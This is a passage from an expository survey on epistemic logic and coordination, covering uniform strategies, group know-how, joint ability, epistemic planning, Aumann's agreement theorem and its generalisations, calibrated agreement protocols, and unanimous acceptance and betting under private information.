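Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate these with a card game for two robots, here called Ann and Bob. Each gets one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen, and sees only that card. Ann can keep her card or exchange it for the one left in the deck. At the same time, Bob can keep the usual ranking or change it so that the queen beats the ace, while the ace still beats the king and the king still beats the queen. They both win if Ann's final card beats Bob's.

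Suppose Ann has the ace and Bob has the queen. If Ann keeps any ace or king and Bob leaves the ranking alone, they win in every deal that either of them considers possible. Each can therefore check that this strategy works. But they don't have constructive common knowledge, because all six possible deals are linked through pairs that Ann or Bob can't tell apart, and no uniform strategy wins in all six. When Ann has the queen, she must exchange it if Bob has the king and keep it if he has the ace, but she can't tell which he has.

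Now suppose Ann has the queen and Bob has the ace. No strategy wins in both deals that Ann considers possible, so she can't identify a winning one. If they showed each other their cards, they would know that Ann should keep hers and Bob should change the ranking. Bob could also lead without seeing her card. He could tell her to keep a queen but exchange a king, and then change the ranking himself.

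The people who work out a strategy don't have to be the ones who carry it out. In another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples, a company must decide how and when to start production but can't recognise the state of the market. Two consultants each recognise a different phase of the market. At one point, they can tell the company what to do only by working together.

Constructive knowledge explains why the robber fails, but not why Ann and Bob fail to choose the same time. Ann and Bob know the conditions, so their strategy has to cover only one state. It is common knowledge that "both act at dawn" works in that state, and also that "both act at dusk" does. Jamroga and Ågotnes say that robbers who can't talk should all be able to "separately identify the same winning strategy", but their definition requires only that there is a strategy everyone can recognise as successful, and there may be several.

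### A vote that needs both agents

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use a separate operator for know-how. S_G φ means group G has a strategy that achieves φ in one step, as in coalition logic. K_G φ means G has distributed knowledge of φ. H_G φ, "G knows how to achieve φ", is true when a single choice of actions by the members achieves φ from every state they cannot rule out by pooling their information.

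In one of their examples, two agents, Ann and Bob, vote on a change that goes ahead only if both vote for it. There are two possible states. In u, leaving things as they are leads to a good outcome, p, and the change leads to a bad one. In v, the outcomes are swapped. Suppose Ann can tell the two states apart but Bob cannot.

| Statement | In u | In v |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has a strategy for p (S_a p) | true | false |
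| Ann knows how to achieve p (H_a p) | true | false |
| Bob has a strategy for p (S_b p) | true | false |
| Bob knows that he has one (K_b S_b p) | false | false |
| Bob knows how to achieve p (H_b p) | false | false |
| Together they know how to achieve p (H_{a,b} p) | true | true |

In state u, either Ann or Bob can secure p by voting against the change. Ann knows this, but Bob doesn't, because for all he knows the state is v, where he can't secure p alone. In v, they must both vote for the change to secure p. Under the logic, they count as knowing how to secure p as a group, because Ann's information identifies the state.

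This does not mean that Bob knows how to vote. He could ask Ann, but he doesn't need to if he knows that she can tell the states apart and wants p. He should then vote for the change in both states, and Ann will block it in u and let it through in v. Because the change needs both votes, Bob's yes leaves the decision to Ann. If one vote were enough, he should vote against the change, again to leave the decision to her.

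Naumov and Tao give a complete set of axioms for the three operators. The axiom that governs how groups combine their know-how is Epistemic Cooperation:

H_G(φ → ψ) → (H_{G′} φ → H_{G∪G′} ψ), if G and G′ have no members in common.

Suppose Ann knows how to ensure that the van gets through if the gate opens, and Bob knows how to ensure that the gate opens. Then together they know how to get the van through. To see why the axiom holds, let each group make the choices it knows will work. No agent belongs to both groups, so the choices don't conflict. The combined group can rule out every state that either group can rule out, so both sets of choices still work in all the states that remain. After the move, φ → ψ and φ are both true, so ψ is true too.

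It follows that if Ann knows how to achieve φ and Bob knows how to achieve ψ, together they know how to achieve both. Hawke shows that this can fail when they can't communicate. Suppose each picks 0 or 1. Let φ be false only if Ann picks 1 and Bob picks 0, and let ψ be false only if Ann picks 0 and Bob picks 1. Ann can ensure φ by picking 0, and Bob can ensure ψ by picking 0. But φ and ψ are also both true if they both pick 1. To achieve both, they face the same problem as with dawn and dusk, because they must pick the same number without knowing which one the other will pick.

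Naumov and Tao's operator therefore describes a group that can choose a strategy together. They chose distributed knowledge with such groups in mind, for example a panel of experts, and left a version based on common knowledge for later work.

### Joint ability

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, deal directly with the problem of several working plans. On their account, each agent discards inferior strategies in a series of rounds:

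1. At level 0, every agent keeps all the strategies it could follow, meaning those that always tell it what to do when its turn comes.
2. At each further level, an agent discards a strategy if it has kept a better one. One strategy is better than another if the agent believes that it succeeds whenever the other does, given what the other agents have kept so far, and does not believe the reverse.
3. The agents are jointly able to reach the goal if and only if every combination of the strategies that survive all levels reaches it.

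Step 3 separates this account from coalition logic, which requires only one successful combination. When Ann and Bob choose between dawn and dusk, neither time is better, so they discard neither. Two of the four remaining combinations fail, so Ann and Bob are not jointly able to succeed.

Ghaderi and colleagues test the definition on a small game with two agents, P and Q. F is some fact that neither can change. P acts first, doing either action A or something else. Q sees what P did, then also does either A or something else. The agents have no prior conventions about what their actions mean.

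| Example | Goal if F is true | Goal if F is false | What we are told about their knowledge | Jointly able? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P does A and Q does not | P does A and Q does not | Nothing | Yes |
| 2 | P does A and Q does not | Q does A and P does not | Q knows that P knows whether F is true | Yes |
| 3 | Q does not do A | Q does A | Q knows that P knows whether F is true | Not necessarily |
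| 4 | Q does not do A | Q does A, or neither does | Q knows that P knows whether F is true | Yes |

In Example 1, F makes no difference. P discards every strategy that does not begin with A, and Q discards every strategy that answers A with A. They succeed even if they have opposite beliefs about F, one of which must be false.

In Example 2, P knows whether F is true and has only one right action in each case. It does A if F is true and something else if F is false. Q knows that P will choose correctly, so Q can tell from P's action whether F is true. Q must do A if P did not and something else if P did, so it also acts correctly and they reach the goal.

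The agents cannot reach the goal of Example 3 if Q does not know whether F is true, even though P can do anything. P could signal whether F is true by using one of two codes. P could do A only when F is true, with Q doing the opposite of P, or P could do A only when F is false, with Q copying P. Either code works if both agents follow it, but they fail if they follow different ones. P has no reason to prefer one code, so Q can't tell what P's action means. If Q knows whether F is true, the agents are jointly able to reach the goal, because Q can ignore P.

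Examples 2 and 3 show that a group may be able to reach a demanding goal but not a less demanding one. Any outcome that meets the goal of Example 2 also meets that of Example 3, but the extra requirement on P in Example 2 rules out the second code. Similarly, Ann and Bob are able to both act at dawn if that is their goal, but if their goal is only to act at the same time, they are not able to achieve it. In coalition logic, by contrast, a group that can achieve something can also achieve whatever follows from it.

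Example 4 relaxes the goal of Example 3 slightly further, and the agents can reach it again. If F is false, P is now safe as long as it does not do A, whereas doing A succeeds only if Q does A too, so P discards A. If Q sees P do A, it can therefore conclude that F is true and that it must not do A itself. If P does something else, Q can still safely avoid A, which is necessary if F is true and harmless if F is false. If Q already knows that F is false, it may do A after P's safe action, but this does not affect the outcome.

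### Why true belief is not enough

In Examples 2 and 4, Q must *know* that P knows whether F is true. A true belief that P is right about F isn't enough, because Q may hold it for the wrong reason. In Ghaderi and colleagues' counterexample for Example 2, F is true and P believes it is true, but Q believes that F is false and that P also believes it is false. Q is right that P's belief about F is correct, but wrong about what P believes.

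Q then expects P to avoid A. Q sees no way to reach the goal if P does A, so it has no reason to discard the strategy of responding to A with A. P does A, as it should, and they fail if Q does A as well, which it may.

One way to exclude such cases is to add axiom T, which turns belief into knowledge. The other way is to let the agents keep some false beliefs but require that, if Q believes P has a certain correct opinion about F, P does have it. If it is common knowledge that P knows whether F is true, then in Examples 2 and 4 it is also common knowledge that the agents are jointly able to reach the goal.

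An agent can also spoil a plan by not knowing how good its own position is. If Ann has a strategy that would succeed whatever Bob does, but doesn't know this, she may not rule out others that fail. But the agents are jointly able if they all correctly believe that one combination of strategies works and also believe that no other does.

Joint ability is a strict standard because it requires success to be certain. Hawke's account of ability without communication is similar, and he deliberately sets aside how real people solve such problems. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often settle on an option that stands out. If dawn stood out enough for Ann and Bob each to be 80% sure that the other would choose it, both would have reason to accept. But they would not be jointly able to succeed in Ghaderi and colleagues' sense, because they might choose different times.

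### Planning without prior agreement

Researchers in epistemic planning write programs that plan both physical actions and what agents will learn along the way. In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) study agents who share a goal but do not negotiate a joint plan in advance. Each agent plans everyone's actions and checks each step from the point of view of the agent who has to take it.

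In their main example, Ann is going on holiday and wants Bob to be able to get into her flat. She could leave the key under the doormat, and he could take it and open the door. This plan works if both carry it out, but Bob doesn't know where the key is.

To find the fault in this plan, Ann has to take Bob's perspective. Suppose the key is already under the mat. From Ann's point of view, Bob is certain to get it if he looks there. But Bob considers it possible that nothing is under the mat, so from his point of view looking there may fail. The definition requires Ann to judge Bob's step by what he knows, so she can't count on him to take it. She therefore adds a phone call to tell him where the key is. She doesn't have to tell him to pick it up and open the door, because he can work that out himself.

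A planner of this kind treats communication as one more action, which an agent can choose without being asked. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives the example of a father who phones an employee and says he wants to get hold of a present, but does not ask where it is. If the employee knows which post office has it and adopts his goal, the employee can plan to tell him. The paper describes the earlier work on such plans as one of several possible designs for planning with many agents, since agents may also compete, form coalitions or commit to a plan in advance.

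In Engesser and colleagues' work, agents act one at a time, so each can learn from what the others have done. P and Q also take turns in Example 3, but taking turns doesn't help Q because P's action has no agreed meaning. If P could tell Q whether F is true, they would succeed.

Sometimes the agent with the information has no way to pass it on. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, analyse an extreme case in which one agent can act but knows nothing about the current state. The other always knows the state but can neither act nor see what its partner does. They prove that the current state can never become common knowledge between the two agents. The agent that acts can still succeed if one course of action works in every state, but it cannot use its partner's knowledge.

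### What talking beforehand settles

Most of the dispute disappears when a group's members can talk freely and reliably before they act. If Ann proposes dawn and Bob agrees, it no longer matters that dusk would also have worked. Naumov and Tao describe members of a political faction who meet to share all their information and work out a strategy. The meeting turns their distributed knowledge into common knowledge. Coalition logic's assumption that a group can succeed if a working strategy exists is therefore close to correct for such a group.

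The simpler logics are also easier to check. A computer can check whether a formula of alternating-time temporal logic holds in a model in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. When strategies must be uniform, checking is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Jamroga and Ågotnes's logic can express more than its main rivals that require uniform strategies, and it is no harder to check.

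But the critics are right that a strategy must not depend on information that the group lacks. A gang of robbers can't open the safe if none of them knows the code, however long they discuss it. Talking also helps only if the members keep to what they agree. Hawke notes that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma probably wouldn't cooperate just because they could communicate, and that they would also need to bind themselves to a common goal. He assumes that his own agents share goals, and joint commitment would provide something similar.

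Ann and Bob do not need perfect communication. As when there was only one plan, a single message makes both confident enough to act if it is likely enough to arrive and also states the time.

In these logics, a strategy either ensures the goal or does not. Real plans often differ in their chances of success, and people may disagree about those chances. If Ann thinks dawn is the better time and Bob thinks dusk is, they can settle on one only if one of them changes their mind or gives way.

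## Can agents who know each other's opinions still disagree?

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two agents can't hold different opinions about how probable something is if they start from the same probabilities and their present opinions are common knowledge. Suppose Ann has told Bob that dawn will probably work, and he has told her that he doubts it. They respect each other's judgement, but neither changes their mind. Then either they started from different probabilities or their present opinions are not common knowledge.

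### Aumann's theorem

The theorem applies to agents with a common prior, a single probability distribution from which all their beliefs follow once each adds its own information. The probability that an agent gives an event after adding its information is its posterior. The theorem is then:

If Ann and Bob have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that her posterior for an event A is q_a and his is q_b, then q_a = q_b.

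The proof uses the reachability test for common knowledge. Let Pr be the prior and P the set of all reachable worlds. Anything that is common knowledge is true at every world in P, so Ann's posterior is q_a and Bob's is q_b at each of those worlds.

1. P consists of whole cells of Ann's information partition, because any world she cannot tell apart from a reachable one is itself reachable.
2. In each of these cells, P_j, her posterior is Pr(A ∩ P_j)/Pr(P_j). So Pr(A ∩ P_j) = q_a Pr(P_j).
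3. Adding these equations for all her cells in P gives Pr(A ∩ P) = q_a Pr(P).
4. P also consists of whole cells of Bob's, so Pr(A ∩ P) = q_b Pr(P) by the same steps. Since Pr(P) is not zero, q_a = q_b.

Both posteriors equal Pr(A ∩ P)/Pr(P), the probability that someone would assign to A if they knew only what is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann and Bob may have different private information, but if both know each other's posteriors, both know that they both know them, and so on, that information cannot have moved either posterior away from this shared value.

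Aumann wrote that he published his agreement theorem "with some diffidence" because it is mathematically trivial once one has the right framework. Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, prove the theorem for any number of agents, and for agents who describe their uncertainty with quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities. They conclude that the theorem depends on how agents update on new information, not on anything specific to classical probability.

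Agents who know each other's posteriors can still disagree if those posteriors are not common knowledge. Aumann's example has four equally likely worlds and an event that occurs in worlds 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether the world is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob can tell only whether it is world 4. In world 1, her posterior is 1/2 and his is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob can't rule out world 3, where Ann couldn't rule out world 4, and in world 4 he would be certain of the event. So he does not know that she knows his posterior, and Aumann's agreement theorem does not apply.

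### Taking turns to state an opinion

Agents can make their opinions common knowledge by stating them. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied two agents who take turns announcing their posteriors, each revising its own after hearing the other's. They proved that if the agents have a common prior and each starts with finitely many information cells, the announcements eventually stop changing, and the two posteriors are then equal.

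Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and the event is that the number is 3 or 4. Ann learns only which of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the number. Bob learns only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. The number is 1, so Ann starts with a posterior of 1/3 and Bob with 1/2.

| Announcement | Numbers it rules out | Reason | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
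| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | She would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | He would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | She would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | None | He would say the same for 1, 2 and 3 | 1 to 3 |

Bob changes his mind after Ann says 1/3 for the second time. If the number had been 4, she would have started with {4, 5, 6}, and his 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, making her certain of the event. Because she says 1/3 again, he can rule out 4.

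Before anyone spoke, each already knew the other's opinion. Bob's posterior was 1/2 for every number Ann thought possible, and hers was 1/3 for every number he thought possible. But Bob didn't know that she knew his, because he thought the number might be 4, in which case she would have thought 5 and 6 possible too and couldn't have been sure of his opinion. As with the muddy children, public announcements changed what the agents knew about each other's knowledge, and this changed what Bob believed about the number.

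The two now agree on a probability of 1/3 for an event that is false. This is also the opinion they would have formed by pooling their information, but agents who agree do not always reach the pooled opinion. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin and Bob another, and the event is that both show the same side. Each has a posterior of 1/2 whatever they see, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement. They agree at once, and it is common knowledge that they do, but if they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match.

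People can also know each other's opinions without knowing how much evidence those opinions are based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with the same uniform prior about how biased a coin is, and each tosses it privately. If one gets a single head and the other a single tail, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. They would have the same two probabilities if each had tossed four times, with the first getting three heads and the second getting one. If each knows that the other tossed once, both move to 1/2 as soon as they state their opinions. If neither knows how often the other tossed, each may give more weight to their own tosses. Aumann concludes from his theorem that they would keep revising and announcing their opinions until these were equal, though reporting the tosses would be quicker.

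All this assumes that announcements become common knowledge, which any uncertainty about delivery times prevents. Gonczarowski and Moses prove an agreement theorem that holds despite such uncertainty, using their notion of common knowledge between events. Suppose Ann's posterior is q_a at one event and Bob's is q_b at another. If this is common knowledge between Ann at her event and Bob at his, then q_a and q_b are equal. The proof follows Aumann's, but adds up the probabilities of whole histories. It requires that each of the two events happen at most once in any history, and that the opinions concern something whose truth does not change with time. The second requirement excludes opinions about whether it is raining today, for example. Ann may write on a wet Monday that it is certainly raining today, and Bob may read this on a dry Tuesday, certain that it is not. They do not really disagree,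 because "today" refers to different days.

Gonczarowski and Moses also show that agents who exchange posteriors reach agreement in finite time despite the delays. This holds if there are finitely many possible starting conditions and each message includes its sender's clock time and repeats the clock time on the message it answers, as email replies often do.

### From opinions to decisions

People who must settle on a plan have to agree on what to do, which may matter more to them than agreeing on a probability. In the 1980s Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach independently extended Aumann's theorem to decisions of any kind. Tarbush (2011), in a paper also called *Agreeing to disagree*, sets out their result and an objection to it. The result needs two assumptions about how agents decide:

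- The agents are like-minded, meaning that they would make the same decision if they had the same information.
- Their decisions obey the sure-thing principle. If an agent would make a certain decision on learning any one of several mutually exclusive facts, it also makes that decision on learning only that one of them is true.

If Ann would choose dawn whether she learned that the river is low or that it is high, she should choose dawn when she doesn't know which it is.

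Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann chooses x and Bob chooses y. Ann chooses x in each of her cells in the reachable set P, so by the sure-thing principle she would choose x if she knew only that the world was in P. Likewise, Bob would choose y on the same information. Since they are like-minded, x = y. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the decision is to state a posterior.

Like-mindedness is a strong assumption because it covers what the agents want as well as how they reason. Suppose Ann and Bob both give success a probability of 0.8, but Bob would lose 9 by acting alone and Ann would lose only 3. His threshold is then 0.9 and hers is still 0.75, so she accepts the plan and he declines, even if all of this is common knowledge.

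Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the proof applies the sure-thing principle to states of information that no agent could be in. Tarbush illustrates this with a coin in a box. Ann looks into the box, and Bob sees her looking but can't see the coin. Ann's two cells are "heads" and "tails". The proof combines them into a single set and relies on what she would do if that set were her information, which should mean that she doesn't know which side is up. But in both worlds of the set she does know which side is up, and Bob knows that she knows. If the set were her information, she would know that she knows which side is up and yet not know which side is up.

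The formal result still holds, as Tarbush points out, but it becomes hard to say why an agent's decisions should obey the principle. This objection does not apply to Aumann's own theorem, because the ratio Pr(A ∩ P)/Pr(P) is well defined even if no one could have P as their information.

Tarbush's solution is to list the statements each agent knows to be true, knows to be false, or is unsure about, and to let decisions depend only on statements about the outside world. Ann's being unsure about the coin is then an ordinary state, since the list contains nothing about who knows what. The language must be rich enough that, for any two different states of information an agent could be in, there is some statement the agent knows to be true in one and false in the other. Moses and Nachum had proposed a similar restriction to relevant information. They did not need the rich language, but they needed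 a stronger sure-thing principle that also covers facts that are not mutually exclusive.

For joint plans, it is a serious limitation that decisions cannot depend on what others know.

Dov Samet found a way round this in 2010 by comparing agents with one another. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet’s (2010) agreement theorem*, states the assumptions in epistemic logic:

- The interpersonal sure-thing principle: if Ann knows that Bob is at least as well informed as she is, and knows what he decides, she makes the same decision.
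- There is a "dummy" agent who knows nothing except what is common knowledge.

Suppose the decisions of Ann, Bob and the dummy are all common knowledge. The dummy knows that Ann and Bob are each at least as well informed as it is, so it copies both of them. It can make only one decision, so theirs must be the same. The argument doesn't require combining Ann's cells into a state of ignorance she couldn't be in, and her decision can depend on what she knows about Bob's knowledge.

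Tarbush proves the theorem for knowledge in S5 and also for belief in KD45, where agents may act on false information. He finds the belief version worrying in one case. Suppose there are two worlds, one with good conditions and one with bad. In both, Ann believes conditions are bad and Bob believes they are good. Without a dummy, the other agreement theorems allow them to make different decisions. Adding a dummy who is merely unsure about the conditions forces them to make the same decision, although Ann's and Bob's beliefs have not changed.

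The trouble seems to come from the interpersonal principle. In this logic, one agent is better informed than another if it has settled opinions on more questions, whether or not those opinions are true. Copying a better-informed agent makes sense if that agent's information is knowledge, but if the information may be false, the dummy is just copying whoever is most certain. Tarbush's theorems without a dummy avoid this case by assuming, roughly, that the agents' information varies enough from world to world.

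### What common belief and announcements each achieve

*Agreement Theorems in Dynamic-Epistemic Logic* (Dégremont and Roy, 2012) proves agreement theorems for belief without using numbers. Dynamic epistemic logic studies how announcements and other events change what agents know and believe. In the paper's models, each agent ranks all worlds from most to least plausible. It believes whatever is true in the most plausible of the worlds that its information does not rule out. Agents have a common prior if they rank the worlds the same way.

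Agents in these models can have false beliefs, because the actual world may not be the most plausible one. But their information is always true, since it never excludes the actual world. Under these conditions, common belief about opinions is enough for agreement. If Ann and Bob rank worlds by plausibility in the same way, they can't have a common belief that she believes φ and he does not. Aumann assumed common knowledge, which is a stronger condition.

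The theorem also requires the ranking to be well-founded, meaning that every non-empty set of worlds has a most plausible member. This is automatic when there are finitely many worlds. *The Temporal Mind* (Dégremont 2010) gives a counterexample with infinitely many. Let the worlds be the integers, and let Ann and Bob both consider larger numbers more plausible. Ann can narrow the number down to a pair such as {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob to a pair such as {2, 3} or {4, 5}. The larger number in Ann's pair is always even, so she always believes that the number is even. Bob always believes that it is odd, because the larger number in his pair is. Their disagreement is common knowledge even though they have the same ranking.

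Dégremont also shows that agents would have trouble telling whether the theorem applies to them. The usual language for these models cannot express that two agents have the same prior. For example, if Ann and Bob both know which world they are in, every statement in this language has the same truth value whether they rank the worlds alike or in opposite ways. A prior concerns what an agent would have thought with different information, and a language that describes only the agent's present knowledge and beliefs may leave that out. The theorem has a finite proof in a richer language with names for individual worlds.

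Common belief ensures agreement, and agents can reach it through announcements. In *Agreement Theorems from the Perspective of Dynamic-Epistemic Logic*, Roy and Dégremont (2008) distinguish conversations about whether a statement was true when the agents began talking from conversations about whether it is true now. If the agents have a common prior and there are finitely many worlds, both kinds of conversation end in agreement, but one may lead the agents to the opposite answer from the other.

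Suppose conditions are good and Ann knows this, but Bob does not believe it. They are discussing the statement "conditions are good and Bob doesn't believe it". When Ann announces that she believes this statement, Bob learns that conditions are good, which makes the statement false. Both now believe that the statement was true before the announcement, and neither believes that it is still true.

The distinction makes no difference for a statement about the weather, which no announcement can change, but it may matter for a joint plan, since "Bob is unsure whether to come" can become false when somebody says it. *Agreeing to Disagree in Probabilistic Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2010) likewise argues that models of Aumann's result should represent communication explicitly, and that common knowledge matters less to the result than people often think.

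### Why should agents have the same prior?

John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If he is right, rational agents always have a common prior.

Aumann saw that his theorem could count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly, but he did not consider this evidence conclusive. Even people who respect each other's intelligence may suspect each other of systematic errors in judging probabilities, such as those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. Tversky suggested to him that people may also ignore information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

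The dispute affects what a conversation can achieve. If Ann's and Bob's opinions differ because they have seen different things, her opinion is evidence he should take into account. If they differ because of their priors, Bob would learn something about how Ann thinks but nothing about the weather, and Aumann thinks it makes no sense to reconcile their opinions in this way.

Even a common prior is not enough without further assumptions. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists four that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. The agents must have common knowledge:

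- of which prior they share;
- that each of them updates it by conditioning on their information;
- that each of them knows what they know (axiom 4);
- that each of them updates only on truths.

Lederman shows that a natural weakening of any one of these makes disagreement possible. If Bob thinks that Ann may have started out more optimistic than he did, he need not infer from her high probability for success that she has seen anything encouraging, even if their priors were the same. The last assumption fails in Tarbush's case of opposite beliefs about the conditions. If the prior gives each of the two worlds a probability of 1/2, Ann's posterior for good conditions is 0 and Bob's is 1. They have the same prior and a common belief that they disagree completely, because in either world one of them has updated on something false.

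*Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) derives an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior. It replaces the prior with several conditional requirements, including that two agents with the same information hold the same probabilities. This is weaker than requiring all their beliefs to come from one distribution. But someone who rejects Harsanyi's argument would probably reject this requirement too, because it is very close to what Harsanyi was arguing for.

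The theorem is perhaps most useful when people clearly disagree, because it narrows down the possible causes. If Ann and Bob have stated their opinions openly and still differ, they may have different priors, one of them may distrust the other's reasoning, or one of them may have been misled. More discussion will resolve only some of these problems.

### Near agreement and its cost

Ann and Bob seldom need to agree exactly. Monderer and Samet showed that a version of Aumann's theorem holds for common p-belief. An averaging argument bounds the disagreement. Suppose it is common p-belief that Ann's posterior for A is q_a and Bob's is q_b, and let F be the p-evident event that guarantees this. Whenever F occurs, Ann's posterior is q_a and she gives F a probability of at least p. If x is the prior probability of A given F, then q_a is an average in which x has a weight of at least p, so q_a lies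 between px and px + (1 − p). The same is true of q_b, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. With common 0.99-belief, they differ by at most one percentage point.

People also tend to state opinions as ranges. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is between 0.8 and 0.9, it cannot also be common knowledge that Bob's is between 0.6 and 0.7, because the probability given P must lie in both ranges. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) combines this with a weakened form of common knowledge with two parameters, δ and ε. The bound on the gap between the posteriors then depends only on δ, ε and the widths of the ranges.

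In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that if two agents with a common prior exchange a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ), their opinions will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of messages does not depend on how many possible worlds there are or how much the agents know.

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) reach a similar bound without assuming that anyone has a prior. Their example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the model makes a prediction about a new case, the doctor responds with another, and they continue until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome.

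Both parties must be calibrated, but they don't need a common prior. For example, across all the days when the model predicted 70% in a given round, just after the doctor had predicted 50%, the outcome should have occurred 70% of the time. The doctor's predictions must meet the same standard. Bayesian agents with a correct prior satisfy this condition, but agents can satisfy it without being Bayesian. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that satisfies it, whoever the other party is.

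If both agents are calibrated, then over a long enough series of days their predictions come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is because a calibrated answer to a prediction improves on it. On the days when the answer differs from the prediction by more than ε, the average squared error falls by more than ε². If those days make up more than a fraction δ of the total, the average over all days falls by more than ε²δ. Since the squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. Longer conversations therefore improve accuracy more.

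With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which would be impractical for doctors, but this is a worst case and actual conversations may be much shorter. Agreeing on what to do takes fewer rounds. Each party names only the action it thinks best, such as a treatment or a test, and they stop when each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 with the same numbers, however many outcomes are possible. This standard suits decisions with a threshold. If Ann's probability of success is 0.76 and Bob's is 0.74, she would accept a plan with a threshold of 0.75 and he would decline it. But each expects the other's choice to be only 0.04 worse than their own, so it matters little which of them gives way.

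*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats aligning AI systems with people as a problem of this kind, in which N agents must agree on M tasks to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Aumann's theorem covers the case of one task, exact agreement and a common prior. Much earlier work on alignment also in effect requires exact agreement between two parties. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge and must agree exactly without a common prior. Collina and colleagues' bound is uninformative in that case because it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

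Calibration is easier to check than a common prior, but checking it takes a long record of predictions and outcomes, which a one-time joint decision does not provide. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues' guarantee applies to two Bayesians who share a known and correct prior, so it still relies on the disputed assumption of a common prior. Their protocol for choosing actions also has the model calculate the best action according to the doctor's values, so it does not cover agents who want different things.

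## When will everyone accept the same proposal?

Agents who want different things can still accept the same proposal if each expects to gain from it. Suppose a proposal binds nobody unless everyone accepts it. Ann can then accept without fear of acting alone. But Bob may know something about the proposal that she doesn't, so his willingness to accept it may be evidence that she would gain or lose from it.

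### What a yes tells the others

Suppose Ann can see the conditions but Bob can't, and he thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely. If both accept, they carry out the plan together, and each gains 1 in good conditions and loses 3 in bad ones. Based only on his own information, Bob expects to lose 1 from the plan, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. But the plan goes ahead only if Ann also accepts, and she accepts only in good conditions. Bob should therefore accept, because he gains 1 if the plan goes ahead and loses nothing if it doesn't.

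Let Y mean that everyone accepts, and let G_i mean that agent i gains if the proposal goes ahead. Bob does not believe G_b, but he does believe that he will gain if everyone accepts. That second belief is the one that matters:

B_i(Y → G_i)

The formula is true when agent i gains in every world that is compatible with its beliefs and in which everyone accepts. If the agent is unsure how much it will gain, the corresponding condition is a positive expected gain, given its own information and Y.

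Bob can satisfy this condition only because he knows how Ann decides. If she said yes whatever the weather, he would learn nothing from her answer and should refuse. An agent that is sure somebody else will refuse satisfies the condition trivially, because it considers no world possible in which everyone accepts. Its own answer then makes no difference, so a group can get stuck with everyone refusing a proposal they would all like.

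The same reasoning can waste information when several agents each know a little. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have a private forecast that is right 80% of the time, and each needs to be 75% sure of good conditions to accept. Ann's forecast is bad. If the other two accept only when their forecasts are good, then given that both accept, she is 80% sure of good conditions. She should therefore accept despite her own forecast. But if all three always accepted despite bad forecasts, their answers would carry no information. In equilibrium, an agent with a bad forecast accepts about 4% of the time, which lowers the 80% to the required 75%.

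Economists who study voters with different information have found that majority rule uses this information efficiently if there are enough voters, while unanimity rule leads to mistaken decisions. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that this work takes the proposal as given, and that unanimity rule is still common. For example, a 1939 US law allows certain debts to be restructured only if all creditors agree. Majority rule also cannot replace unanimity when a plan needs everyone to take part and nobody can force them to.

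### Why nobody should accept a pure bet

Ann's yes is good news for Bob because the same conditions benefit both. In a bet, whatever one side wins the other loses, so the other side's yes is a warning. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, illustrate this with two agents, here called Ann and Bob, who have partial information about a number from 1 to 5. The number is related to the conditions as follows:

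| Number | Probability of this number with good conditions | Probability of this number with bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The number is 3, but Ann learns only whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob learns whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Someone suggests a bet in which Bob pays Ann a dollar if conditions are good and she pays him a dollar if they are bad.

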